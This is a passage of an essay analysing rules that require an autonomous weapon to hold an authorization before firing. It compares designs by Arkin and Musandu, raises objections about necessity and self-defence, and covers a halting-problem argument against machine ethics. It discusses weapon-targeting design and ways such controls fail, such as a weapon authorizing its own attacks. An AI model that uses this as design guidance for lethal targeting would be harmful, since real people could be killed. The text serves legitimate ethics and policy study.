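If an authorization obliges a robot to fire, the robot seems to lose a freedom that human soldiers have. A soldier who sees an enemy reading a letter from home may decide not to shoot, even though the enemy is a lawful target and the order covers him.

The licensing rule requires only a permission to fire, not a duty. But a robot without a duty to fire still needs some reason to hold fire, and its designers may not have given it one. If the control software proposes an attack on everyone the order covers, the robot won't spare any of them.

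The difference could be large. Arkin cites S. L. A. Marshall's US Army study of 400 men in the Second World War, in which 80% had the opportunity to fire at enemy positions but only 15% did, or about one in five of those who could have. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at his figures. Arkin also cites a study of the Korean War, according to which half of the F-86 fighter pilots never fired their guns.

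Suppose 100 enemies come within range and the order covers 40 of them. A prohibition-only robot may attack all 100, and a robot under the licensing rule may attack 40. If human soldiers fired on only one occasion in five, they would attack about 20. The rule would then prevent 60 attacks compared with the other robot, but the army would still attack twice as many people as it would have done with soldiers. (Commanders who want robots to win battles might not see this as a fault.)

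### Necessity may need judgement on the spot

Critics including the philosopher Andreas Matthias and the roboticist Noel Sharkey doubt that software can replace human judgement about the use of force. Whether a killing is necessary can depend on details that nobody wrote down beforehand. For example, a soldier looking into the ditch might see that shooting the trapped guard, who has no ammunition, would achieve nothing.

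The licensing rule partly avoids this problem, because the commander who writes the order judges necessity. Similarly, in the design of Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, the people who deploy the weapon decide whether military necessity exists. He argues that a weapon that decided this for itself would be "self-willed".

But the commander has to judge before the robot encounters anyone, so the rule is better at preventing unnecessary killings that she could foresee than those that depend on the details of the encounter. The robot spares the lone soldier if no order covers him, even though it doesn't understand why his death would be pointless. It can't make the judgement that would save the trapped guard if an order does cover him.

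Giving the machine more judgement would not obviously be safer. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to build ethical machines, concluded that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response was proportionate. AI has improved greatly in the six years since, but better reasoning wouldn't give the machine an agreed way to compare a museum with a hotel. A cautious design could use the machine's judgement only to cancel attacks. If the machine then wrongly decided that a death was pointless, it would hold fire, so its mistake would not kill anyone.

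### Missed attacks and the defence of others

Musandu also complains that a governor like Arkin's could become a "choke" that blocks many legitimate attacks. War involves more situations than programmers can write rules for, including the armoured farm lorry driving at a friendly patrol.

His own design offers a compromise. If the orders have approved an attack in advance, the weapon may carry it out. If the attack is neither approved in advance nor forbidden, the weapon refers the decision to a human operator. If it is forbidden, the weapon blocks it. If the weapon's rules give conflicting answers, it waits for new sensor data. The weapon would therefore refer both the lone soldier and the armoured lorry to a person, who could reject the attack on the soldier and approve the one on the lorry. This keeps the main benefit of the licensing rule, but it fails when there is no radio link or no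 time to consult the operator.

For those cases, designers could give the robot a standing authorization to defend people under attack. Musandu includes a similar rule, under which the weapon responds to hostile action by attacking the source. Another of his rules lets the weapon attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile. That rule would largely defeat the purpose of requiring an authorization, because the weapon could authorize its own attacks.

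Some of the worst mistakes also happen under a standing authorization for defence. The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in self-defence. The aircraft that attacked the Kunduz hospital was supporting troops on the ground. Devitt and colleagues report that most attacks on hospitals in Yemen came during dynamic targeting, in which forces attack at short notice without the usual planning. A robot with a narrow order for its convoy and a broad one for self-defence may kill more people under the broad one.

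Designers can limit the danger without leaving the patrol undefended. They could authorize the robot to fire only if the lorry is heading for friendly troops, has ignored a warning, and is close enough to hurt them soon. They could also let the robot disable the lorry first.

### Can any program decide such questions?

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argued in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that no computer can always choose the right action, even when there is one and the computer has all the information.

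Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a program, H, that always gave the correct answer. A programmer could use it to build another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D receives the code of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input.
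2. If H answers "it stops", D runs forever.
3. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.

If D stops when run on its own code, H must have output that D runs forever. If D runs forever, H must have output that it stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

Englert and colleagues extended this result to the more practical question of whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction. No method can answer this correctly for every program, even if all the programs are certain to finish quickly on every input. For any program B, one can write a quick program that runs B for a limited number of steps and carries out a harmful instruction only if B stops within the limit. Longer inputs allow more steps, so some input triggers the harmful instruction if and only if B eventually stops. A method that could always detect whether a program will carry out a harmful instruction would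 therefore solve the halting problem.

In their military example, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some self-driving cars that travel in convoys, to make them crash. An army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their software, and a drone must use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. No drone can judge this correctly for every possible autopilot.

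The result is correct, but a robot checking one proposed shot has a much easier problem than predicting what an arbitrary program will do. The authorization for the bridge truck has six conditions. If the robot also has 50 prohibitions with ten conditions each, it has to look up at most 506 facts to finish the check.

The choice of rule matters even in the drone example. The drone can try one input after another on the autopilot, and if the software is malicious, the drone will eventually find an input that proves it. A drone that needs this proof before it may attack will never attack a harmless convoy, though it may find the proof too late to stop a malicious one. If the drone may instead attack unless it can show that the software is harmless, harmless convoys remain open to attack, because there is always another input to try and testing can never rule out malice.

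The objection has more force against a claim that a robot will never fire without authorization, because that claim covers all the robot's future behaviour. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Engineers can still write a simple program to control the weapon and prove that program correct. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply such a proof in a form that a computer can check, although they would prefer that nobody developed these weapons. They also concede that the cases in which a machine must fail may be rare and artificial.

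A proof of this kind could show that the weapon never fires without a matching record, but not that the vehicle in the camera image is a truck. The Patriot system's error was a misidentification of this sort. Englert and colleagues also warn that governments could misuse the theorem by excusing a robot's crimes as mathematically unavoidable. That excuse would be false for a robot that only has to check a finite list before each shot.

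### The missing comparisons

None of the three designs comes with a test comparing the same missions with and without an authorization requirement, so there are no measurements of how many killings the requirement prevents. Solanki and colleagues published checkpoint simulations in 2026, after Arkin's, but they tested whether language models follow written rules, not whether an authorization requirement changes whom a robot attacks.

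The error calculation needs data on how often the recognition software and the authorization check fail together. The example images from the minimally just project don't provide it, and neither Arkin's simulations nor the model by Zurek and colleagues could, because both assume that the machine identifies its targets correctly. None of this work provides evidence on how broadly commanders would write their orders if a robot needed one before it could fire.

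Part of the reason may be that, as *Programmed to Obey* (2025) observes, the vast majority of the literature on autonomous weapons is about whether they would break specific rules of the law of war. Killing the lone soldier breaks no such rule on the usual reading, so a study that counted only violations would miss it.

Researchers also lack agreed methods for such a test. Nallur called validating ethical machines an unresolved problem, and noted that many projects only check whether the machine resolves a well-known dilemma as expected. *Meaningful Human Command* reports that there is still no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* called on states to set up a process for developing common good practices on testing and verifying military AI.
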